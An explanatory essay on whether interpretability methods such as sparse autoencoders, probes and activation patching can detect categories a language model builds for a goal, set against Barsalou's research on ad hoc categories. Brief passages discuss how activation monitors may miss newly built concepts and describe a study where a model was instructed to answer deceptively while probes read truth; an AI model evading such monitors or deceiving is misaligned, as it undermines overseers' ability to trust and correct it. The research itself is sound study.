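# Can interpretability find the concepts a model builds for a goal while it plans?

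## The question and the tools used to study it

People often group things by purpose. Children, pets and family heirlooms have little in common, but they are all things to save from a burning house. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called groupings that people build for a new goal "ad hoc categories". A large language model, a program that learns from a lot of text to predict what comes next, can also produce a sensible list of things to save. The list alone is weak evidence of a grouping inside the model, because it could come from articles about house fires in the training text or from a separate judgement about each object.

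Three questions are open. Does a model form an internal grouping for its current goal? Does it use that grouping to plan, for instance when choosing what to fetch first and what to leave? And can interpretability tools, the methods researchers use to study what happens inside a model, detect the grouping if they describe every input with one list of features fixed in advance? Each question needs its own answer, because a model could form the grouping and then plan without it, and a grouping that shapes the plan could still be missing from the list.

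### Inside a language model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this process as a running total in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so earlier information stays available. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. The vector at one layer for one token is called an activation, and nearly all the methods below work on activations.

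Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, the multi-layer perceptron, which works on one token at a time and adds associations stored in the model's weights. Attention consists of many heads running in parallel. From the current token's activation, a head computes a query q. From every token up to that point it computes a key k and a value v. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies across:

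weight on token i = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d)

output of the head = the sum of (weight on token i) × vᵢ, passed through one more learned matrix

The number of entries in the query vector is d, and the softmax function turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one. In the phrase "a scared, winged creature", a head whose queries match adjectives can add information about "scared" and "winged" to the activation for "creature". The model then assigns a higher probability to "fly" or "dart" than to "stroll" as the next word.

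Attention is the most obvious way a goal could change how a model groups things. If a prompt mentions a fire before it lists somebody's possessions, attention heads can carry information about the fire to the tokens "dog" and "photo album", whose activations will then differ from those the same words would produce in a shopping list. Only experiments can show whether that difference amounts to a shared property such as "worth saving".

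Researchers call a property that a model represents a feature, and they usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. To measure how strongly an activation x expresses a feature, they take the dot product of x with a vector pointing in that direction. The activation for a description of the Matterhorn would score high along the directions for tallness, symmetry and mountain peaks. Models appear to represent far more features than an activation has numbers, which is possible because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. This packing, known as superposition, causes some interference between features. That features are directions is a working assumption with a good deal of support, though Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point to models in which it fails for some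 concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders and the fixed dictionary

Because of superposition, a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, and reading a model neuron by neuron gives a muddle. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most widely used attempt to separate the features again. It is a small network that researchers train on a large stock of activations while leaving the language model itself unchanged. It takes an activation x and computes

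z = f(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = Dz + b′

The vector z has many more entries than x. The function f sets most of them to zero, either by cutting off negative values or by keeping only the K largest. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives its strength, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of a few columns plus a constant. Training adjusts W_enc, D, b and b′ to minimise, on average over the training activations,

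‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets their relative weight. Nothing in the formula rewards finding the concepts the model itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat whether the method finds those concepts as a separate question that needs its own tests.

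The columns of D form the dictionary, and each column is a latent. In the best-known application, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent of the latents never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to its coverage. The researchers described their set of features as incomplete.

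Training produces each latent as an unlabeled column of numbers. To label it, researchers collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they share. For one latent, Templeton and colleagues found that the top twenty texts were all about the Golden Gate Bridge. They then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score from 0 to 3 how well texts that activated the latent fitted that description. There are millions of latents, too many to label by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual automated procedure in *Position*. A language model receives texts on which the latent is strong and texts on which it is weak, and proposes a concept that separates them. A model then marks whether further texts contain that concept, and the researchers check whether the marks agree with the latent's strength on those texts.

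Labels of this kind are guesses, and they can depend on which texts are chosen. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection the example texts came from. This is a particular worry for ad hoc categories. Suppose a latent normally tracks sentimental value and, during a fire, helps identify what to rescue. The twenty strongest examples from general text would probably show wedding rings and old letters, so the label would leave out rescue.

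The dictionary and its labels are fixed after training, while the strengths in z change with every token. The list of latents is therefore complete before anyone sets the model a new goal. A grouping that the model builds for that goal can appear only as a pattern of strengths over existing latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are at their best in discovering unknown concepts, by which they mean concepts the researcher could not have named beforehand, but the dictionary must still contain those concepts.

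This question matters for overseeing AI systems because a monitor that checks activations only for known features may miss a concept the model has built for a new purpose. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more important to monitor activations directly.

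### Probes, patching and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations. The most common kind computes w · x + c for an activation vector x and predicts that the property is present when the result is positive, so the learned vector w is a direction in activation space. To look for "worth saving in a fire", researchers would collect activations for many objects in fire prompts, label each object as saved or left behind, and fit w. A probe needs no dictionary, but it does need labels. Sharkey and colleagues note that it can therefore find only concepts that somebody was already looking for and could define precisely.

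Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects a model's output. Researchers run the model on one prompt, store an internal state, and copy it into a run on a different prompt. If they take activations from "the capital of Italy is" and insert them in the right place in "the capital of France is", the answer changes from Paris to Rome. This identifies the states that the difference between the two answers depends on, but gives no information about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer must be a city. For an ad hoc category, a natural test would be to copy states from a prompt about a fire into one about packing for a holiday, with the same objects in both, and check whether the model then picks the objects it would pick in a fire.

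Researchers can also patch a single step of attention. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to do this. Patching a head's output changes what the head adds to the activation. Patching its query changes which earlier tokens it matches, and patching the keys and values changes what it finds there. The distinction matters because a goal might change either the search or the descriptions of the things searched.

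Steering changes the strength of a feature during a run. With an SAE, the researcher picks new strengths z′ and replaces the activation x with x + D(z′ − z). This edit keeps the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing x with the SAE's output would delete that part, so any change in behaviour might come from the deletion. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. Effects like this show that a direction can influence the output, but ten times the normal maximum is far outside the range seen in ordinary use.

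### Readable information and used information

A probe can find information in a model's activations even if that information has no effect on what the model does next. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a model chose among about fifty candidates. When it chose the wrong one, a probe on the final layer still recovered the correct one 74 percent of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

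In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They ranked the latents of an SAE by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12 percent of the top latents appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared latents flipped up to 27 percent of the answers, while removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half, where removing shared latents flipped 12 percent of answers and removing probe-only latents flipped 8.5 percent. The evidence that shared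 latents have a larger effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much larger it is, and all of it comes from one model on one task.

Probes can also miss states that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer states changed the model's answer, although probes could extract little about the count from them.

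A probe used to study plans may also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode from a model's activations the path it had not chosen in a small symbolic world. In one design, the decoder could succeed by elimination, because once it identified the chosen path, it could infer the other. After a redesign removed this loophole, accuracy was 52 percent against a chance level of 50, a difference that could easily be luck. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked any representation of the other path, since the failure shows only that this probe did not find one. A probe could also supply the answer itself in the burning house example. If the activation for "dog" carries the feature "living thing", the probe can itself learn that living things get saved, and its success would be no evidence that the model had grouped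 the dog with the heirlooms.

Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers patched along a direction with two components. The first tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. The patch carried the signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model did not normally use. The opposite error can occur when a model has spare routes, because blocking a route it normally relies on then changes little.

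Sen Sharma and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence in their work on goals in programming tasks. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for writing code, lists of two to four sub-tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. In the outputs of 122 attention heads, they found a state from which they could generate a description of the next sub-task three tokens before its code began, correctly in over 90 percent of cases. Copying the state from a Python context into a C++ one made the model carry out the same operation in C++ up to 96 percent of the time. Another language model judged these matches and gave credit for partial ones, so the percentages are somewhat inflated. Cutting off the 122 heads from the task description left performance largely intact, while cutting off 250 reduced it sharply, as one would expect if the model had other routes to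 the same information. The goal state could be read and could direct behaviour, but it encoded an operation that the prompt had already spelled out. The experiment did not test whether such a state also groups unlike things into a category.

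## How people build categories for a goal

To test whether a model groups unlike things for a goal, researchers first need to know what such a grouping looks like. The best evidence comes from experiments on people. These build on work from the 1970s, in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues described how the properties of things come in clusters. An animal with feathers probably also flies and builds nests, and probably does not have gills. Psychologists call this clustering the correlational structure of the environment. Taxonomic categories, such as birds, follow this structure. Birds share many properties with each other and few with fish or vehicles, so people see them as a group without needing a reason to.

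*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) describes the category of "things to take from one's home during a fire", whose members include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. They share no cluster of properties, and the dog has far more in common with mammals outside the category than with the stereo. Someone who knows only that a thing belongs to the category cannot predict whether it has fur, a plug or a name. People still treat these things as a category because doing so helps them achieve a goal, in this case escaping with as little loss as possible.

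For his experiments, Barsalou counted a category as ad hoc if it cut across correlational structure and most people rarely thought of it. A category can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Things to take on a camping trip cut across correlational structure for everybody, but only a first-time camper has to work out what belongs. Barsalou later introduced the term goal-derived category for any grouping that serves a goal and cuts across correlational structure, whether it is new or familiar. He chose the categories for the experiments by intuition and made no claim about ad hoc categories in general, since nobody can list them all.

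### Typicality, memory and the effect of a goal

Most people find a chair a better example of furniture than a bookcase. Psychologists call this typicality, and they had found it in every common category they had studied. Barsalou tested whether ad hoc categories also have it or whether people see all their members as equally good examples. He compared nine common categories, including birds, fruit and tools, with nine ad hoc ones, including ways to make friends, things that can float and plunder taken by conquerors. Twelve students rated six members of each category from 1 to 7. On average, one student's ratings correlated with another's at .56 for the ad hoc categories and .50 for the common ones. When twelve other students ranked the members instead, the correlations were .54 and .57. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with so few categories and raters, the experiment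 could have missed a modest one. The results do show that ad hoc categories have typicality, because the students' ratings would not have correlated if they had seen all members as equally good examples.

The pattern held even for categories with a sharp definition, such as things that can float. Students agreed that some objects were better examples than others. One of Barsalou's explanations is that things meet a condition to different degrees or more or less often. For example, a sailboat floats more often than a basketball. In another experiment, students agreed closely on how to rank six items even when they disagreed about which of them belonged to the category.

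Ad hoc and common categories differed in how people recalled their members. Barsalou asked twenty students to name the first four members that came to mind for each category. For a common category, 84 percent of the students gave the most popular answer, compared with 56 percent for an ad hoc one. The eighty answers per category included about 20 different items for common categories and 37 for ad hoc ones.

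Barsalou then tested recall. Thirty-six students each saw 48 words in twelve groups of four. A third of the students saw common categories and a third saw ad hoc categories, both with a label before each group. The rest saw groups of unrelated words, with a row of Xs in place of each label. He matched the three lists for how frequent the words were and how easy they were to picture. After three minutes on another task, the students wrote down every word they could remember.

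| | Common categories | Ad hoc categories | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | .58 | .42 | .33 |
| Groups with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 9.42 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Words recalled from each of those groups (of 4) | 2.94 | 2.72 | 2.15 |

Students with ad hoc categories recalled words from no more groups than students with unrelated words did. A concept such as "can fall on your head" was apparently no easier to find in memory than an arbitrary cluster. But once students reached an ad hoc group, they recalled more of its words, so the category helped to link its members in memory. When Barsalou gave the labels as cues, recall rose from .42 to .59 for the ad hoc categories and from .58 to .73 for the common ones. The gap between the two kinds of category hardly narrowed, which suggests that the links from an ad hoc category to its members were also weak.

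The experiment that bears most directly on the role of goals went in the opposite direction, from members to category. Twenty-four students saw sets of four items and tried to name a category that covered all four. One set was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico, and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half of the students first read a short story about somebody with a goal. In the story for this set, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia, knows he will be dead within a week if he stays in Las Vegas, and starts thinking about alternatives. None of the stories named the category.

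Without a story, students rated the ease of finding an ad hoc category at 4.29 out of 7. With one, they rated it at 6.33. Six judges then sorted the students' labels by meaning, and Barsalou calculated how far the labels agreed:

A = (number of labels + 1 − number of different concepts) / number of labels

The agreement score is 1 when every label expresses the same concept. It rose from .59 without a story to .90 with one. For twelve labels, that means about two different concepts instead of about six. For fruit, birds and sports, a story made almost no difference to ease (6.94 without, 6.83 with). Agreement on those labels fell slightly, from .98 to .89, because students given a story tended to write more specific labels, such as "John's favorite fruit".

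The experiment had no group that saw a story without the items, so students may have taken their labels from the stories alone. Anyone who had read about Roy could write "ways to escape the Mafia" without looking at the items. The results for sets of unrelated words make this less likely. Students who read a story with these sets offered a label for only 14 percent of them, compared with 31 percent for students who read no story. The story readers seem to have checked the items against the goal and given up when nothing fitted.

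Barsalou thinks it is useful that people don't think of categories built for a goal until they need them. A chair could be used as emergency firewood or to prop a door open, and a person who thought of every such use whenever they saw a chair would be constantly distracted.

### What makes a good example

Barsalou explains typicality in both kinds of category by similarity. He borrows a formula from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which two things become more similar as they share more properties and less similar as each has more properties of its own. For an item with the set of properties A and a category concept with the set of properties C, it reads

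similarity = θ f(A ∩ C) − α f(A − C) − β f(C − A)

In the simplest version, f adds up the weights of the properties in a set, and θ, α and β determine how much shared and unshared properties count. The more similar an item is to the concept, the more typical it is. The concept of a bird contains the properties that most birds have, so the best examples are the birds that most resemble other birds. Psychologists use the term "family resemblance" for an item's average resemblance to the other members of its category.

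Barsalou proposed that the concept behind an ad hoc category contains only the properties that matter for the goal and gives all others a weight of zero. For "things not to eat on a diet", the relevant properties are being edible and being high in calories. Every member is edible, so only calories can make one food a better example than another. A doughnut and a block of cheese can both be excellent examples even though they hardly resemble each other. People compare each member with the concept, as they do for birds, but the result is a different kind of ranking because the concept contains different properties.

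An ideal is a property that a category member should have to serve the goal best. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. Barsalou (2026) points out in the encyclopedia article *Ad Hoc Categories* that an ideal can matter even if few or no members have it. The best example of a goal-derived category may therefore be far from the average member.

In a study published in 1985, Barsalou measured how much ideals and family resemblance each contribute. Members close to the ideal may also resemble the other members, so a plain correlation could credit one factor with the effect of the other. A partial correlation removes this overlap. With typicality as x, the factor of interest as y and one other factor as z, it is

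r(x, y without z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

This is the correlation between the parts of x and y that z cannot predict. Researchers can remove further factors in the same way. The study found:

| Partial correlation with typicality | Taxonomic categories | Goal-derived categories |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average member | .71 | .05 |
| Closeness to the ideal | .45 | .44 |

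Squaring these figures gives the share of the remaining variation that each factor explains. Similarity to the average member explains about half of it in taxonomic categories and almost none in goal-derived ones. Ideals explain about a fifth in both kinds of category.

Ideals therefore also shape categories that are not derived from a goal. People judge how typical a vegetable is partly by how nutritious it is, although vegetables also resemble one another. In these results, resemblance to the average member stops affecting typicality only in the goal-derived categories. A member also becomes more typical the more often a person has used it for the goal.

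### From a goal to a category

In 1983, Barsalou could not explain how people work out which properties are relevant to a goal, and he thought an explanation would require a theory of problem solving. He published a fuller account of how people construct these categories in 1991, which the encyclopedia article summarises. His main example is a person in Glasgow planning a holiday.

The person begins by calling up a frame for the activity, which is a mental outline with attributes to fill in. The frame for a trip has attributes for the location, the transport and the things to pack. At first the location could be anywhere, so the person refines it by adding a constraint, such as being reachable by train, and an optimisation, such as having as few stops as possible on the journey. The refined attribute then works as the concept for a new category. For someone in Glasgow, it might pick out Inverness,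 London, Brussels and Paris. The person chooses one, say Inverness, and fills in the other attributes in a similar way.

The constraint and the optimisation do different jobs, which a small piece of notation makes clear:

category = all places p for which train(p) is true

choice = the p in the category with the smallest value of stops(p)

The constraint determines whether each place qualifies, and the optimisation ranks those that do. This ranking would explain where ideals come from. If the person wants as few stops as possible, the ideal destination is one reached without stops.

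The four places in this example are all cities, so they hardly cut across taxonomic categories. The things people pack in a suitcase do so more clearly. People choose them for being small, light and essential, so a shirt, a toothbrush and a book form one category, though they otherwise belong with clothing, toiletries and written materials.

The person also has to find candidates, and memory holds no ready list for a new category. Barsalou suggested in 1983 that people generate possible members from familiar categories and test each one. To find restaurants for watching a sunset, someone might go through the nearby Indian restaurants, then the seafood restaurants, and check whether each one faces west and has large windows and a clear view. During this search, the new category may exist only as a set of conditions. A language model that judged each object separately would likewise need no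 single representation of the whole group.

People can also build a concept by changing one they already have. Someone furnishing an office may turn "desk" into "desk with a large surface", and a dieter may turn "salad" into "salad without dressing". People can combine properties too, as in "things that are flammable and near a heat source" or "gifts that are expensive or unusual". In each case the person starts from a description and then looks for things that match it. Classic theories of taxonomic categories assume the opposite order, in which people see many birds and gradually notice what they share.

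On this account, the category is the part of the plan that connects an entry in the frame, such as things to pack, with the objects in the wardrobe that the person will put in the suitcase. The evidence for these steps is weaker than the evidence about typicality, because the 1983 experiments recorded ratings, lists and labels but did not track people as they formed a plan. Barsalou still considers how people construct ad hoc categories an open question, and writes that computational and neural models of the process would be a significant contribution.

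### How a new category becomes a familiar one

A category stops being ad hoc when a person uses it often enough. Somebody holding their first garage sale has to work out what to sell, but after several sales the category is familiar. According to Barsalou, repeated use strengthens the links among the properties in the concept and between the concept and its members. Eventually the person can recall members directly instead of generating and testing candidates.

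An experiment by Brian Ross and Barsalou supports this. People who have just seen a list of words can usually estimate how many were, for example, fruits, even if nobody warned them about the question. A likely reason is that each fruit automatically brings the category to mind, which leaves a rough count in memory. At first, people in the experiment could not do this for ad hoc categories. After they had worked with the categories repeatedly for a week, their estimates were as good as for common ones. Barsalou described the experiment in 1983 as work in progress and gave no figures, so it is better evidence that the change happens than of how fast it happens.

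Some goal-derived categories are so useful that they get their own word. "Food" covers apples, salmon and bread, which come from plants, animals and human manufacture, but it leaves out most plants and animals. "Buyer", "merchandise" and "payment" name attributes in the frame for buying. Barsalou's 2021 chapter, *Categories at the interface of cognition and action*, also describes how people build categories for the situation at hand, then keep them because the situation recurs.

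This makes it harder to choose test cases for language models. Models are trained on a large part of the written record, which includes a lot of food, luggage and diet advice, so they may store these groupings as firmly as they store birds. To test whether a model can build an ad hoc category, researchers need goals that are unlikely to appear in its training text. Even then, the text will include many examples of people building such categories. Linguists can now find these examples automatically from phrases such as "and stuff" and "or whatever", and from lists that name a few members and leave the reader to infer the rest.

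### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Some researchers use the term far more broadly. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest that the stability of concepts may be an illusion and that people construct every concept, category and word meaning afresh each time they use it. On this view, the concept of a bird differs between people and, within one person, between occasions and even from one microsecond to the next. Casasanto and Lupyan argue that the concepts that seem stable come from the same processes as the obviously improvised ones. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, use this idea to reinterpret research on whether the language people speak affects how they think. *Ad hoc concepts as a fundamental operating principle of the brain?*, an article on the Psychonomic Society's website, describes all categorisation as starting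 with an ad hoc category built to suit the situation.

Good evidence suggests that concepts vary with context. Truman and Kutas (2024) review many of the experiments in *Flexible Conceptual Representations*. In one, people defined the same words, such as "bird", twice, two weeks apart, and each person's two definitions overlapped by only about 66 percent. In another, reading "emerald" made people faster to respond to "cucumber", which is also green, but only if they had just done a task that drew their attention to colour. A brain-imaging study is more directly about grouping. Participants watched short clips of animals and looked for repeats of either a behaviour, such as eating or fighting, or a kind of animal, such as primates or birds. The same clip produced different patterns of brain activity under the two instructions. The researchers proposed that attention makes the differences that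 matter for a task more distinct and shrinks the others.

Barsalou accepts that concepts vary in this way, and he argued for it himself in the late 1980s under names such as "concept instability" and "context dependence". He objects to using one term both for representing a category differently on different occasions, which can happen with any category, and for putting together a category that cuts across correlational structure because a goal requires it. He writes that both are important and "should not be lumped together".

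Barsalou's narrower use is more helpful for research on language models. Nearly every activation depends on context, so under the broad definition every model has ad hoc concepts and there is nothing to test. For example, a sentence about cherry-stained lips can bring out the colour of cherries, and one about cherries rolling across the floor can bring out their shape, but neither puts cherries into a new group with other things.

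Casasanto and Lupyan are still right to doubt a sharp line between building a concept and retrieving one. Barsalou's own results support this doubt. He found that one process of comparison could account for typicality in both ad hoc and common categories, and that practice turns ad hoc categories into common ones. Two proposals accept this while keeping some stability in concepts. In *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, Hernández-Conde (2017) separates the concept a person stores from the version they produce on a given occasion. Truman and Kutas suggest that researchers ask how likely each piece of information is to become active, and how strongly, instead of arguing over whether each concept has a fixed core. In their account, prior knowledge sets the starting values and the current situation updates them. A language model has a rough counterpart to both ideas, because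 its weights stay the same from one prompt to the next while its activations change.

### Five marks to look for in a model

Barsalou's findings suggest five signs of an ad hoc category that researchers could look for in a language model. He did not draw up this list or propose it as a test for machines, and parts of it go beyond the human evidence, which comes almost entirely from what people said, wrote and remembered.

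1. The grouping cuts across taxonomic categories. In a prompt about a fire, the model should represent the dog and the photo album as alike in some respect that affects what it saves. The test should also include close relatives that do not belong, such as an old telephone directory next to the album. Otherwise the model could pass by sorting objects into familiar kinds.

2. The grouping appears only with the goal. Barsalou's experiment with the stories provides a design: present the same items with and without the goal, and use taxonomic categories as a comparison, since they should change little. A prompt with an unrelated goal is also necessary, because any added text changes a model's activations to some extent.

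3. Ideals determine the order of the members. The strength of the grouping should follow how well each item serves the goal. Ideals also affect typicality in taxonomic categories, so this is weak evidence by itself. It becomes much stronger if resemblance to the average member predicts nothing once researchers have taken the ideal into account, as in the 1985 results.

4. The model composes the grouping from parts and does not retrieve it whole. If the traveller from Glasgow no longer insists on going by train, places across the sea should enter the category and the preference for few stops should stay as it was. A model that had memorised a list of holiday destinations would have no reason to adjust it in this way. This mark also separates new categories from familiar ones, because a stored category such as food could cut across taxonomy and have ideals too.

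5. The grouping becomes more stable with use. In people this took a week of practice. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so any change there would have to show in the activations, for instance if the model represented the category more consistently the tenth time it came up than the first. Over the course of training, a category that the text mentions constantly, such as food or luggage, could also acquire a feature of its own.

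## How context regroups concepts inside a model

The simplest way to test whether a language model can handle ad hoc categories is to ask it for their members. *Getting Situated* (Edinger and Goldstone, 2022) did this with models that are now mainly of historical interest. The older ones, Word2Vec and GloVe, store a single vector for each word and use it in every sentence. BERT computes a word's vectors from the text around it, as current models do. If ad hoc categories depend on the situation, BERT should have its largest advantage on them.

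For common categories, the researchers used published lists of the items people name when given a category such as precious stones. For ad hoc categories, they used 91 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what children often lose (teeth, toys, money, homework and gloves). Each model produced up to 200 words per question and scored one point for each of the seven most popular human answers it included.

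All the scores were low. In their first 20 words, the best models found about two of the seven answers for common categories and about one for ad hoc ones. After 200 words, the models with fixed vectors still averaged fewer than 0.5 correct answers per ad hoc question, while the BERT models averaged about 1.5. The gap grew when the researchers turned each question into a short scene, such as a clown performing in the opening act of a circus. The BERT models' average rose to about 3, while the models with fixed vectors barely improved. Sensitivity to context therefore helped most where the category depended on the situation. But many of these questions are only a loose test of goal-derived categories, because people can see why the answers belong together without considering a goal. Balloons and pies, for example, belong together because clowns usually carry them.

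### Newer tests of grouping and typicality

The board game Codenames is a closer match in one respect, because players have to find a link between words that happen to be on the board. One player knows which nine of the 25 words belong to the team and gives a one-word clue that should lead a teammate to several of them. The other words belong to the opponents or to nobody, except for the assassin, which immediately loses the game for the team if the teammate guesses it. Hakimov, Pfennigschmidt and Schlangen (2025), in *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames*, had language models play both roles against a simple program that uncovered one of its own words per turn. They generated new boards, so the models could not have memorized the solutions.

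The most informative comparison uses words from familiar categories such as birds, kitchen utensils and countries. On the easy boards, all the words in a category belonged to the same team, and the seven models that the researchers examined in detail won every game they completed. On the difficult boards, the words in each category were spread over both teams, the neutral words and the assassin. The clue "bird" would point to the opponents' words too, so the player needs a clue that links words across categories, such as one bird, one utensil and one country. No model won more than 29 percent of these games.

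There were only ten Codenames boards of each kind. A model could lose because the clue was bad, the teammate misread a good clue, or the opponent was faster. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A Codenames clue can be based on a rhyme or a film title as well as a shared use, so even a perfect player might never form a category for a goal.

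In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model, which neither test does. They studied common categories in more than 40 models, drawing on the classic experiments on typicality by Rosch and others. They used an algorithm to cluster 1,049 words by their vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement at each model's best layer averaged about .55. They then checked whether "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does, as human ratings of typicality suggest. In most models, the correlation between closeness and typicality was below .2, and weaker still in the layers that separated the categories best.

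These models therefore encode which items belong to the same category much better than how typical each item is. This matters for ad hoc categories because one of their distinguishing features is that an ideal determines how typical each member is. If a model's vectors hardly reflect typicality among birds, a researcher who finds no typicality order among things to rescue cannot tell whether the model lacks the category or the measure is too crude. The measure here is fairly crude because it compares a word's vector with the vector for the category name and doesn't test what the model would answer if asked about typicality.

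### A stock example is a poor test

The burning house example is an especially weak test of whether a model can build a category, because the model may recall the answer instead. The example has appeared in psychology papers since 1983, and Edinger and Goldstone call it canonical.

To avoid this retrieval problem, a test needs a goal that the model has not seen before, which is hard to guarantee. Edinger and Goldstone describe a passenger on a sinking cruise ship who has to work out that a basketball could keep somebody afloat, a use the passenger may never have considered. But that example has been published, so a model may have seen it in training. Outsiders usually cannot search a company's training text to check whether a goal is new, so it is safer to generate goals by combining conditions at random. A researcher might ask which household objects would keep a heron off a balcony table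 during a power cut, if a four-year-old has to carry them there. Probably no article lists them. If the researcher then says the power is back, the model should add a small radio to its list and still leave out the heavy parasol. A model that adjusts its list in this way is at least using the conditions.

Even then, the model might have judged each object separately. To find out whether it represents the suitable objects as a group, researchers have to look at its activations. They also need material organised in a way the model could not have learned from its training text.

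### Familiar words on an arbitrary map

In *ICLR*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 16 common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", and placed them at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk then moves repeatedly from one word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, producing a sequence such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The model, Llama-3.1-8B, receives only this sequence, with no mention of a grid. Because the arrangement is random, the model cannot have learned it in training.

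At each point in the sequence, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens, which gave one vector per word. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the 16 vectors varied most, and plotted the words along them. Early in the walk, the plot showed no grid. After several hundred words, the grid appeared in the later layers, somewhat distorted but easy to recognise.

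The same thing happened when words were arranged on a ring and the model received random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. In one example, "apple" and "orange" sat on opposite sides of the ring. In layer 6, their vectors were still close together, as expected for two fruits, but by layer 26 they were at opposite ends of the plot, matching their positions on the ring.

To measure the change without relying on pictures, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

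E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², added up over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The energy is low when neighbours on the map have similar activations. It would also be zero if all the words had the same activation, so the researchers rescaled the vectors to exclude that case and repeated the calculation. The results were similar but noisier. They also recorded how much probability the model gave to valid next words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before this probability began to rise steeply, so they concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

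They also tested directly whether a word's position on the map affects the model's output. They took the activation for the last word in a walk and changed its first two components to match those of a different word, as if moving it to that word's place on the map. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new location 57 percent of the time. Changing three components raised this to 68 percent, while a random change gave 16 percent. Position on the map therefore has some effect on the output, but the researchers call the method rudimentary and do not think it gives a full explanation.

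### What happens to the old order

Most words in the grid had no strong prior relation to each other, but days of the week do, and earlier work had found that models arrange them in a circle from Monday to Sunday. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days, put them on a ring in the new order and gave the model pairs of neighbours as before. The first two principal components of the model's activations still showed the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the shuffled one. With enough context, the model predicted well according to the new order, even though the old order still accounted for more of the variation in its activations.

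This is roughly what we would hope to find for an ad hoc category. A dog is still a mammal when it is also something to save from a fire, so the new grouping has to exist alongside the old one. A researcher who looked only at the largest differences between activations would have found the usual order of the days of the week and missed the new one.

Familiar structure also persists in richer text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models example descriptions with the matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them supply the word. Llama-3-70B was right 80 percent of the time after one example and 89 percent after 24. The researchers also measured how similar each pair of concepts was inside the model. The similarities after one example correlated at .80 with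 those after 120 examples, and the similarities after 24 examples correlated at .97 with those after 120.

In one variation, the prompt paired a description with a meaningless symbol and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the symbol. As the researchers added correct pairs for other concepts, the model gave the correct word more often. The context led it back to a concept it already had. The results are good evidence that a model can find a concept from a description, which is also how Barsalou thinks people start an ad hoc category. However, every description in the experiment fits something that already has a name.

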